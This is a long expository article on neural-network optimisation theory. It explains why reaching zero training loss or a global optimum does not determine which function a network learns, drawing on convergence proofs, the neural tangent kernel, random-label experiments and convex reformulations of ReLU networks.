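# Why reaching a global optimum does not tell us what a neural network has learned

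## Training loss, global optima and the many networks that share them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The weights determine which output it returns for a given input. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a collection of examples come close to the correct answers.

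Proofs show that training can bring the error on the training examples down to zero in sufficiently wide networks, meaning those with many computing units in each layer. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that this leaves a further question open. Many settings of the weights typically reach zero error on the same examples, and they can disagree about other inputs. Because these settings all have the same error on the examples, that error cannot be used to rank them.

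### The training loss and how gradient descent lowers it

Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, write a network as a function Φ(θ, x), where θ stands for the D weights and x for the input. The output consists of q numbers. Training varies θ while the examples stay fixed. After training, θ stays fixed and only x varies.

Suppose there are N training examples, each an input x_i with its correct answer, or label, y_i. The training loss is the average error over them:

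L(θ) = (1/N) · [ℓ(Φ(θ, x_1), y_1) + … + ℓ(Φ(θ, x_N), y_N)]

The function ℓ measures how far an output lies from a label, and it equals zero only when the two agree. When the labels are quantities rather than categories, ℓ is often half the squared difference. A global optimum is a setting of the weights that gives the lowest possible value of the stated objective, and there may be many such settings. For now, the objective is the training loss. A local optimum is a setting that no small allowed change improves, although some distant setting may be better.

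Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each step moves the weights a little way against it:

new θ = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of the examples. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it is easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

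Networks that sort inputs into categories are usually trained with the logistic loss, which no finite setting of the weights brings to exactly zero. The loss only approaches zero as weights that classify the inputs correctly grow without limit. For such networks, "reaching zero loss" means approaching it, and the useful question is in which direction the weights grow.

### More weights than the examples can fix

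Fitting every example exactly means solving qN equations, one for each output number on each example, in D unknowns, the network's weights. When D is smaller than qN, there is generally no exact solution. Chemnitz and colleagues note that the global optimum is then generally unique, so the only remaining question is whether training reaches it. In modern networks, D usually exceeds qN. These networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the training data. A setting of the weights that fits every training example is called an interpolating solution.

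Suppose a network has D weights and q outputs, and its function varies smoothly enough with its weights. For all collections of N training examples except a set of zero volume, the weight settings that fit the examples exactly either don't exist or form a smooth surface of dimension D − qN. For example, a hypothetical network with 1.5 million weights and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 images, has 500,000 equations to satisfy. If it can fit the images exactly, its zero-loss settings generally form a surface of a million dimensions, and every point on that surface is a global optimum.

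Some global optima have different weights but compute the same function. If a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, for example, doubling u and halving v leaves every output unchanged. But there are generally also global optima that compute different functions, and those matter here. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) describes the typical overparameterised loss as having infinitely many global optima whose performance on new data varies.

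Generalisation is performance on data not used in training. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish two error rates. A classifier's empirical error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, when that example is drawn at random from the same source as the training examples. Statisticians usually study the gap between the two. An interpolating solution has zero empirical error, so the gap equals the true risk, and a low training error does not help to estimate it.

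### One example with two weights

The smallest case that shows the problem has two weights and one training example. The network is the linear function w1·x1 + w2·x2. The single input is (1, 2) and its label is 5, so a perfect fit requires

w1 + 2·w2 = 5

This equation describes a straight line in the plane of weights, and every point on the line is a global optimum with zero loss. The counting rule also gives one dimension, since there are two weights and one equation.

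With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the current error, w1 + 2·w2 − 5, multiplied by the input (1, 2). Every step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). If the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1, the output is 0 and the error is −5, so the first step goes to (0.5, 1), where the output is 2.5. The second step goes to (0.75, 1.5), where the output is 3.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to (1, 2).

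If training starts at (3, 0) instead, the output is 3 and the error is −2. The first step moves the weights to (3.2, 0.4), the second moves them to (3.3, 0.6), and they converge to (3.4, 0.8). These weights also fit perfectly, since 3.4 + 1.6 = 5.

The direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so in both runs gradient descent goes straight to the nearest point on the line. The lecture notes in NYU Tandon's *Implicit regularization* (2022) describe the same behaviour for a linear model with squared error and any number of weights. The quantity 2·w1 − w2 never changes during training. It is 0 throughout the first run and 6 throughout the second. The starting point sets this value, and the training example has no influence on it. Changing the optimiser, or the way the weights enter the formula, can lead to other points on the line.

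Suppose the labels come from the rule (5, 0), which multiplies the first input number by five. That rule also fits the training example. The three solutions then compare as follows.

| Final weights | A starting point that leads there | Training loss | Sum of squared weights | Output on the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| (3.4, 0.8) | (3, 0) | 0 | 12.2 | 3.4 |
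| (5, 0) | (4, −2) | 0 | 25 | 5 |

The correct output on (1, 0) is 5. The run from the origin is off by 4, and the run from (3, 0) is off by 1.6. Gradient descent can find the true rule, but only from starting points such as (4, −2), and the training data provide no basis for choosing one of them.

The three solutions differ only on inputs that depart from the direction the training data cover. On (2, 4), which is twice the training input, all three return 10. Adding a second training example, the input (1, 0) with label 5, would leave only one solution, w1 = 5 and w2 = 0. Overparameterised networks resemble the one-example problem, but with far more uncovered directions.

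### Optima under constraints

The training loss is the same at every point on the line, so we can use a second criterion to choose between them. The most common one is the size of the weights, usually measured as the sum of their squares. The problem is then to find the smallest weights that satisfy w1 + 2·w2 = 5, where the only allowed changes are those that stay on the line.

Of the weights with zero training loss, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares. The point (3.4, 0.8) also has zero training loss, but moving a short way along the line to (3.2, 0.9) keeps the loss at zero and reduces the sum of squares from 12.2 to 11.05. So (3.4, 0.8) is a global optimum of the training loss, but it is not even a local optimum when we minimize the sum of squares along that line.

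In larger problems nobody can check every allowed setting, so mathematicians work with a test that uses only slopes. A KKT point is an allowed point that passes it. The initials stand for Karush, who set out the conditions in a master's thesis of 1939, and for Kuhn and Tucker, who published them in 1951. In words, no small allowed move improves the objective at a rate that the slopes can detect. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, gives the exact form for minimising f(x) when some functions h_i(x) must equal zero and others, g_j(x), must not exceed zero:

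−∇f(x) = Σ μ_i·∇h_i(x) + Σ λ_j·∇g_j(x), with every λ_j ≥ 0 and every λ_j·g_j(x) = 0

The left side is the direction of steepest improvement. The right side combines directions that the constraints block, and the final condition removes any constraint that has slack at x. In the two-weight example, let f be half the sum of the squared weights. Its gradient at (1, 2) is (1, 2), which is the direction the constraint blocks, so (1, 2) is a KKT point. At (3.4, 0.8) the gradient is (3.4, 0.8), which is not a multiple of (1, 2), so (3.4, 0.8) is not a KKT point.

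Under mild conditions on the constraints, every optimum is a KKT point. Farina gives an example without these conditions, in which the allowed region ends in a sharp cusp and the optimum, at the tip, is not a KKT point. A KKT point need not be an optimum, which causes trouble for neural networks. It is always an optimum in convex problems, where the objective is bowl-shaped and the allowed region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The two-weight problem is convex, so any KKT point there is an optimum.

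A function of one variable shows why. Without constraints, the KKT test requires only that the slope be zero, and a point with zero slope is called a stationary point. Take f(w) = 3w⁴ − 4w³, whose slope is 12w²(w − 1). The slope is zero at w = 1, where f has its lowest value, −1. It is also zero at w = 0, where f equals 0. But w = 0 is not even a local minimum, because f decreases as w increases from 0, reaching about −0.004 at w = 0.1. Gradient flow from any negative starting point moves right, slows down as the slope approaches zero, and converges to w = 0 without passing it. A proof that the method converges to a stationary point would be correct in this case, even though the limit is not a local optimum.

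The most important constrained problem for classifiers is the margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that classify every training example with an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The margin measures how far the least securely classified example is from being misclassified, after correcting for the size of the weights. This problem is convex for a linear classifier, but adding one layer is enough to make it non-convex. For example, if the output on some example is the product u·v of two weights, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy u·v ≥ 1, but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not. Vardi notes that for a broad class of networks, the KKT conditions are necessary for a solution to the margin problem but do not guarantee even a local optimum, and compares this to finding a point of zero gradient without knowing whether it is a minimum.

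### Four separate questions

Claims about what training achieves tend to run together four questions that have different answers and need different proofs.

1. Does training reach zero training loss?
2. Which zero-loss solution does it reach?
3. Is that solution optimal on a second criterion, such as smallest weights?
4. Does it generalise?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Both runs in the two-weight example reach zero loss but end at different solutions. A solution can also be known exactly without being optimal. The run from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8), although smaller weights fit equally well. Proofs often answer one of the questions while assuming the answer to another. Zhao observes that many theorems about the selected solution assume that training reaches zero loss and show only where it ends up if it does.

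Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to select certain solutions among those with equal training loss. Chemnitz and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a tendency to find global optima that generalise well, which builds good generalisation into the definition. Zhao defines it without that, and warns against reading it as a guarantee of good generalisation. The neutral sense is safer, because a method can have a strong and precisely known bias towards solutions that predict badly. Identifying the bias generally requires studying the path that training takes as well as the final loss. Arora made this case in a workshop talk, *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?*, arguing that the value of the loss does not fully reflect some of what happens along the path of gradient descent.

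Choosing a global optimum that is also best on a second criterion, such as small weights, does not guarantee good generalisation either. In the table above, the solution with the smallest weights makes the worst prediction on the new input, and the true rule has the largest weights of the three. If the true rule had been (1, 2), the training example would have been the same, but the smallest solution would have been right on every input. Preferring small weights is therefore an assumption about the task, though it may be a good one. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the same is true of preferring simple individual models more broadly. They say they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation in the way that classical theory does for the simplicity of a whole class of models.

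## Proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss, and the bad solutions they allow

In 2018 several research groups proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of a sufficiently wide network to zero. This was far from obvious, because the loss is not convex and can have stationary points where training would stop before reaching zero. Most of the proofs take the same approach, which doesn't require knowing which zero-loss solution training will reach.

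### Two inequalities that drive the loss to zero

Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2024), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, set out the recipe for a loss L(θ) whose lowest value is zero. It starts from smoothness, which limits how quickly the slope can change. For some constant β and any two settings of the weights,

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β · ‖θ − θ′‖

where the double bars stand for length. One step of gradient descent with step size η then satisfies

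L(new θ) ≤ L(θ) − (η − βη²/2) · ‖∇L(θ)‖²

If the gradient stayed constant along the step, the loss would fall by η · ‖∇L(θ)‖². The term with β is the most that curvature can subtract from this decrease. When η is below 2/β, the loss therefore falls at every step unless the gradient is zero. With η = 1/β, it falls by at least ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β).

Even where the loss is smooth, training can stall, as gradient flow did at w = 0 on the function 3w⁴ − 4w³. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality excludes such places. It requires, for some positive constant μ,

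½ · ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ · L(θ)

so the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero. Combining this with the guaranteed decrease for η = 1/β gives

L(new θ) ≤ (1 − μ/β) · L(θ)

Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining loss, so the loss shrinks geometrically. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the loss falls along a straight line.

In the example with two weights and one training example, an error of e gives a loss of ½e² and a gradient whose squared length is 5e². Half the squared length is therefore five times the loss, so the PL inequality holds with μ = 5, and β is also 5. With the step size of 0.1, the bound leaves at most a quarter of the loss after each step, which matches the halving of the error. The constants are the same everywhere in the plane, so the same bound applies to the runs from (0, 0) and (3, 0), although they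 end at different solutions. The PL inequality can hold for a loss with a whole line of optima, which makes it usable for overparameterised networks but also means that it cannot determine which optimum a run reaches.

### The neural tangent kernel

The loss of a neural network generally satisfies neither inequality for all weights, so the proofs establish both in a region around the training path. The PL inequality's requirements are easier to understand by following the network's outputs instead of its weights.

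Take a network with a single output, and let g_i be the gradient of its output on training example i with respect to all the weights. When gradient descent corrects the error on example j, it moves the weights along g_j, and this changes the output on example i in proportion to the inner product of g_i and g_j. These products form an N × N matrix:

K_ij = g_i · g_j

The matrix is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let e be the list of the N errors, output minus label, and let the loss be ½‖e‖². (Leaving out the division by N only changes the speed.) Under gradient flow the errors obey

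de/dt = −K e

and the squared length of the gradient is eᵀKe. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, meaning the smallest factor by which K stretches any list of errors, then eᵀKe is at least λ‖e‖², or 2λ times the loss. The PL inequality therefore holds with μ = λ. If λ is zero, some pattern of errors produces no gradient at all, and training can stop with that pattern uncorrected.

In a linear network with two weights, whether λ is zero depends on the inputs. For the inputs (1, 2) and (1, 0), K has the rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), and its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.76, so gradient descent can fit any pair of labels. For the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4), K has the rows (5, 10) and (10, 20), and its smallest eigenvalue is 0. Because the second input is twice the first, the second output is always twice the first output, and no weights can fit the labels 5 and 12.

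### Why great width keeps the smallest eigenvalue positive

In a nonlinear network K changes as the weights change, so a proof has to keep λ away from zero for the whole of training. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, did this for a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a_1 · max(0, w_1·x) + … + a_m · max(0, w_m·x)]

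Such a unit, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), is active when w_r·x is positive and returns zero otherwise. Du and colleagues drew each w_r from a normal distribution, set each a_r to +1 or −1 at random, and trained only the w_r. All inputs had length 1.

For this network, K_ij equals x_i·x_j multiplied by the share of units that are active on both inputs. With many random units, that share is close to the probability that a random unit is active on both, so K is close to a fixed matrix K∞ at the start of training. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of K∞, λ0, is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For two inputs at right angles, λ0 is 0.5. At an angle of 10 degrees, it is only about 0.035 because the two gradients are nearly the same.

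During training, K changes only when units switch between active and inactive on some example. If a unit's weights barely move, it can switch only if it started very close to the switching point, and few randomly initialized units do. Du and colleagues showed that λ stays above λ0/2 as long as every w_r remains within a distance of order λ0/N² from its starting value.

We still have to show that the weights stay that close. While λ exceeds λ0/2, the errors decay exponentially, so each unit's weights move only a finite distance. The factor 1/√m in the formula for f also multiplies each unit's gradient. The total distance is therefore of order N/(√m · λ0) per unit, which is smaller than λ0/N² once m exceeds a constant multiple of N⁶/λ0⁴.

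The argument can use small movement to keep λ large and a large λ to keep the movement small without being circular. If any unit left its allowed region, there would be a first moment at which it left. All the bounds hold up to that moment, and they limit the movement to less than the distance needed to leave, so no unit leaves. The full requirement of Du and colleagues is a width of order N⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), where δ is the permitted probability of a bad random start.

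In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved a similar result for networks with many layers, including convolutional and residual networks, and for stochastic gradient descent. They assumed that any two inputs are at least some distance φ apart. Under this assumption, the squared gradient near a random start is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, which is the PL inequality again. The width they require is polynomial in N, the depth and 1/φ, and they acknowledged that the polynomial is large.

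### How wide is wide enough

Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires N²⁴ · depth¹²/φ⁸ units in every hidden layer, and reduced this to N⁸ · depth¹²/φ⁴. They also proved that λ0 is at least a constant multiple of φ/N². If λ0 is as small as this bound allows, the N⁶ of Du and colleagues becomes N¹⁴/φ⁴. Because λ0 can change the required width this much, researchers have also studied the eigenvalue itself. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024), for example, gives upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks without assuming that the inputs come from a random distribution.

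Later proofs lowered the requirement further. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) requires only one layer of a deep ReLU network to have width N³. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) requires about N^1.5 weights in total for a network with one hidden layer whose units respond smoothly to their inputs. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) has the lowest requirement for deep regression networks. It requires roughly N weights between the last two hidden layers, which a network can have with only about √N units per layer.

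The table gives the values of these powers of N for 50,000 training examples. The last column leaves out constants, logarithms, and factors for depth and the separation of the inputs.

| Proof | Type of network | Requirement | Power of N alone, for N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | Width N²⁴ · depth¹²/φ⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹² units per layer |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | Width N⁸ · depth¹²/φ⁴ | 4 × 10³⁷ units per layer |
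| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | Width N⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ units |
| *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* | Deep, ReLU | One layer of width N³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ units |
| Song and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth | N^1.5 weights | 11 million weights |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth | About N weights | 50,000 weights |

Fitting N arbitrary labels exactly means solving N equations, so no proof can lower the required number of weights much below N. The result of Bombari and colleagues is therefore the best possible in its dependence on N, up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large at realistic sizes. The condition includes the eighth power of the logarithm of N, which is about 190 million for N = 50,000. The proof also requires randomly drawn inputs, layers that do not widen much with depth, and an unusual initialization. The units in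 the last hidden layer start in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite output weights, so the network initially outputs zero, and the scale of the output weights is very large.

Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, had already reported a requirement that grows linearly with N, and proved that it could be lowered by at most a logarithmic factor. They said their result covered the optimisation of all layers, but Song and colleagues object that gradient descent adjusts only the last layer in this proof, which reduces the problem to ordinary least squares.

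For classification, the required width can be much smaller. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) credits Ji and Telgarsky with a proof, for networks with one hidden layer and the logistic loss, in which the width grows only as a power of log N. A classifier only has to put each output on the correct side of the decision threshold, without matching each label exactly as a regression network must.

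Training can fail to reach zero loss even when a network has enough weights for a zero-loss solution to exist. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) reports an experiment with 500 small networks on inputs of 100 numbers each, with between 2,500 and 3,500 training examples. Beyond a sharp threshold in the number of examples, training stopped reaching zero loss. Networks of the same size that fit every example exactly still existed beyond that threshold, so the failures came from the path of training.

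### Landscapes, infinite width and stationary points

Some researchers have tried to avoid the condition on width by studying the shape of the loss, or its landscape. If every local minimum is global, and every other stationary point has a direction along which the loss curves downwards, then gradient descent converges to a global optimum from almost every starting point. In 2016 Kawaguchi proved that every local minimum of the squared error is global for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

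The condition on the other stationary points fails even for linear networks with more than one hidden layer. A network with one hidden layer that multiplies its input by u and then by v can have the loss ½(u·v − 1)². At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero, but the loss curves downwards along the diagonal, so a small disturbance lets training escape. Adding a second hidden layer gives the loss ½(u·v·w − 1)², whose gradient and second derivatives are all zero at the origin. Training that starts near such a point can take a very long time to leave it.

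ReLU networks can also have bad local minima. Safran and Shamir showed in 2018 that networks with one hidden layer commonly have local minima with positive loss, even when a network of the same size generated the labels. Their work also suggested that adding units makes such minima rarer. Landscape results therefore again depend on overparameterisation, and they usually don't bound how long training takes.

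Chizat and Bach (2018) let the hidden layer become infinitely wide and described it by the distribution of its units instead of a list of weights. The output is linear in this distribution, so training with a convex loss such as squared error becomes a convex problem, although each unit still moves nonlinearly. They proved that if gradient flow converges and the starting distribution covers all directions, the limit is a global optimum. If the limit were not optimal, units pointing in some direction could still reduce the loss. The starting distribution would include such units, and gradient flow would make them grow instead of converging. Unlike the proofs based on a nearly constant K, this proof allows units to move far from their starting values. But it assumes convergence, and it gives neither a convergence rate nor a finite width that is enough.

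Two results from 2026 apply to much more realistic networks but reach weaker conclusions. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) covers feedforward networks of any width and depth with smooth units, from any starting point and on any dataset. It proves an upper bound on the smallest squared gradient over T steps that shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/depth). With ten layers, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many steps. The loss can also remain high even when the gradient approaches zero.

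Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proved that gradient descent converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point from almost every starting point. The theorem covers some multi-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Wang also showed that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of zero volume is a global optimum. But zero volume alone does not guarantee that training converges to a point outside that set. For the function 3w⁴ − 4w³, gradient flow converges from every negative start to the single point w = 0, which is stationary but is not the global minimum.

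### The proofs hold equally for random labels

The wide-network theorems for squared error require distinct inputs, because no network can give two different outputs on the same input. They assume almost nothing about the labels. Du and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume only that the labels stay below some fixed size. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) guarantees a perfect fit to "any labels" once the number of weights exceeds the square of the number of examples by a factor that depends on the inputs.

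These theorems don't require labels to be related to their inputs. Suppose someone labels each training photograph by rolling a ten-sided die. The theorems still apply, and a wide enough network reaches zero training loss. But new photographs get their labels from new rolls, so any classifier is right one time in ten on average. Because the theorems' assumptions allow this case, those assumptions aren't enough to prove that a network generalises.

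The same theorems imply that bad global optima exist even for correctly labelled data. If a network is wide enough for the theorems to cover N + M examples, gradient descent reaches zero loss on a training set of N photographs with correct labels and M others with wrong labels. The resulting weights fit the N correctly labelled photographs perfectly, so they are also a global optimum of the loss on those photographs alone, but they give the wrong answer on all M others. This does not prove that training on the N photographs alone would find such weights.

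Any explanation of good generalisation has to use something besides the guarantee of zero training loss, such as the relation between labels and inputs or the way training selects a solution. In Kawaguchi and Huang's experiments, networks covered by their guarantee performed well on new examples after training on a natural dataset, but not after training on a random one.

### What training selects when the weights barely move

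The kernel regime is training in which the weights barely move, so that the network behaves like a fixed linear model. In this regime the convergence proof also identifies the function that training selects. Since K stays close to K∞, the equation for the errors is linear and has an exact solution. Min and colleagues derive the prediction on a new input x at the end of training, for a network whose outputs start near zero:

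f(x) = k(x)ᵀ · K∞⁻¹ · Y

Here Y is the list of training labels, and k(x) is the list of inner products between the gradient of the output on x and the gradients on the training examples. This formula is kernel regression, a standard statistical method. It is exact for the linear example with two weights. For the training input (1, 2) with label 5 and the new input (1, 0), k is 1 and K is 5, so the prediction is 1 · (1/5) · 5 = 1, the same as in the run that started at the origin.

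Kernel regression selects the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that fit the examples. In the linear model, this norm is the length of the smallest change in the weights that produces the function. So training goes to the solution nearest the initial weights, as it did on the line in the two-weight example. If the network's initial outputs are not near zero, the initial function also remains part of the final one.

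Which function gradient descent learns depends on choices that don't affect whether it reaches zero training loss. Du and colleagues note that it can reach zero loss by training only the first layer or only the output layer of their network, but that the two procedures learn different functions. Training a different set of weights changes the gradients g_i, and therefore the kernel. Whether the learned function predicts well depends on whether the kernel suits the task. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say their paper does not explicitly cover performance on test data.

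Practical training rarely resembles this regime. In the proof for one hidden layer, each unit moves less as the width m grows, at a rate of 1/√m, so a very wide network keeps almost the same random hidden units it started with. It fits the data by recombining the features, or intermediate quantities, that these units compute from an input, without learning new ones. Min and colleagues report that networks trained this way fail to learn good features and generalise poorly in practice. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also observe that practical training often leaves the region around the starting weights where their theorems hold.

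In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, from a random start. The change in the weights was 95% as long as the final weight vector. Movement on that scale is also hard to reconcile with a nearly constant kernel.

Outside the kernel regime, a proof has to bound the smallest eigenvalue of K from below while K changes substantially. According to Min and colleagues, such bounds exist only for particular network designs. In linear networks trained by gradient flow, for example, certain combinations of the weights stay constant, which confines the weights to a region where the eigenvalue cannot become too small. The scale of the starting weights largely determines which regime applies, and smaller starting weights lead to more feature learning.

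### Experiments with random labels

In 2017, before these proofs appeared, Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can fit random labels. They randomized the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Liu and colleagues recount that several popular networks still reached zero training error, in about as much time as with the correct labels. According to Bombari and colleagues, about a million weights were enough for CIFAR-10, and 24 million for 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. These networks are far smaller than most of the convergence theorems require.

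The experiment showed that ordinary networks can memorise and that standard training can make them do so. But with random labels every solution is equally useless on new data, so the experiment could not show whether solutions that fit the correct labels differ in how well they perform on new data. Liu and colleagues tested that directly.

They first made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random part of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted them all or training converged. They then started from the final weights and trained on the original images with their correct labels. Finding these starting weights does not require the correct labels.

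Liu and colleagues obtained the following averages over five runs of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new step, and augmentation adds randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images.

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
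| With a weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and a weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Training accuracy was 100% in every case, to within rounding. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the same network trained on the same correctly labelled images reached solutions whose accuracy on new photographs differed by almost 29 percentage points. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four networks on four datasets, and the drop in test accuracy reached 40 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The drop was smaller for DenseNet, one of the four networks. With the bad start, adding more randomly labelled copies lowered test accuracy further.

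From a random start, plain training changed the weights by 95% of their final length, but from the bad start it changed them by only 21%. The effects of the bad start may persist because training made only a small correction, just enough to fit the correct labels, and kept most of what the network had memorised. Likewise, gradient descent in the two-weight example removes the error and leaves everything else as it was at the start.

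Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, meaning a penalty or other deliberate preference for simpler models, matters much more than researchers had thought. Their results support this only in part. Augmentation adds new examples and a weight penalty adds the size of the weights to the loss, so both change the objective. A solution that fits the original images need not be an optimum of the new objective. The recovery to 94.2% therefore shows that changing the objective can guide training away from bad solutions, but not that gradient descent is more likely to find good solutions than bad ones with the same training loss.

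The effect of momentum is harder to explain on Liu and colleagues' account, because momentum changes neither the data nor the loss, yet it nearly closed the gap on its own. At the setting of 0.9 that they used, momentum can make sustained movement in one direction up to ten times faster, so larger effective steps may explain part of the recovery. They acknowledge that a very large learning rate for a few iterations might also help training escape a bad start, but they deliberately kept to standard schedules. Adding random noise to the labels during training might also help.

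The experiment refutes the idea that stochastic gradient descent finds a good solution from any starting point. It does not show that ordinary training ends badly, because nobody would choose such a start in practice. From random starts, the five plain runs varied by only about 0.2 percentage points in test accuracy. Researchers have separately studied how common bad solutions are among all the networks that fit the data by sampling such networks at random.

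The training method can matter as well as the starting weights. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared stochastic gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of curvature to choose the direction of each step. They trained four small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 75 random starts per method, and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. The quasi-Newton method reached considerably lower training loss on all four networks. Its loss on test images then rose sharply as training continued on three of them, but not on the fourth, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input.

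Yu and Morozov also searched for paths between pairs of solutions along which the training loss stays low. The solutions from stochastic gradient descent had lower barriers between them, except in the autoencoder. Yu and Morozov take this as support for the view that stochastic gradient descent finds broad, connected valleys whose solutions generalise better.

The quasi-Newton solutions in Yu and Morozov's comparison fitted the training data more closely, however, so it does not isolate the effect of which solution a method reaches among those that fit equally well. When they instead stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods had comparable test losses. Besides differing in their use of curvature, the methods used different amounts of data per step. The quasi-Newton method used all the training images, while stochastic gradient descent used 64. Test loss is also an imperfect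 guide to accuracy, because a classifier's loss can rise when it becomes more confident in a few wrong answers, even if the number of errors stays the same.

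## Theorems about the best network under a size penalty, and whether training finds it

A penalty on the size of the weights breaks many of the ties between zero-loss solutions. Practitioners usually apply it as weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. For a few kinds of network, mathematicians can describe the global optimum of this penalised loss exactly. These descriptions do not take gradient descent into account, so they apply to a trained network only if training reaches or comes close to the optimum.

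### Training as a convex program

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, studied networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

f(x) = α_1 · max(0, u_1·x) + … + α_m · max(0, u_m·x)

With N training examples and a penalty of strength β, the objective is

½ · Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + (β/2) · Σ_j (‖u_j‖² + α_j²)

This objective is not convex, because the units switch on and off and the output multiplies α_j by u_j. Pilanci and Ergen removed both obstacles by changing the variables.

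Each unit is either on or off for each training example. While its on-off pattern stays fixed, its outputs on the examples are linear in its weights. The number of possible patterns is limited. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) gives an example with the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). There are eight combinations of on and off for three examples, but only six can occur here. The third input is the sum of the other two, so a unit that is on for both or off for both must be in the same state for the third.

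We can remove the product by replacing α and u with the single vector v = |α|·u. Many pairs of α and u give the same v and the same outputs. Among these pairs, the penalty ½(‖u‖² + α²) is smallest when ‖u‖ = |α|, where it equals ‖v‖. Choosing the smallest penalty for each v therefore turns the sum of squares into a sum of the lengths ‖v‖.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let D_i be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example on which pattern i is on and a 0 for each of the others. The convex program has one vector v_i per pattern for units with positive output weights and one vector w_i for units with negative output weights:

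minimise ½ · ‖Σ_i D_i X(v_i − w_i) − y‖² + β · Σ_i (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

Linear inequalities require each v_i and w_i to produce pattern i. Pilanci and Ergen proved that this program has the same lowest value as the original objective, provided the network has at least m* units, where m* depends on the data but never exceeds N + 1. Each non-zero vector in the solution gives one hidden unit of an optimal network.

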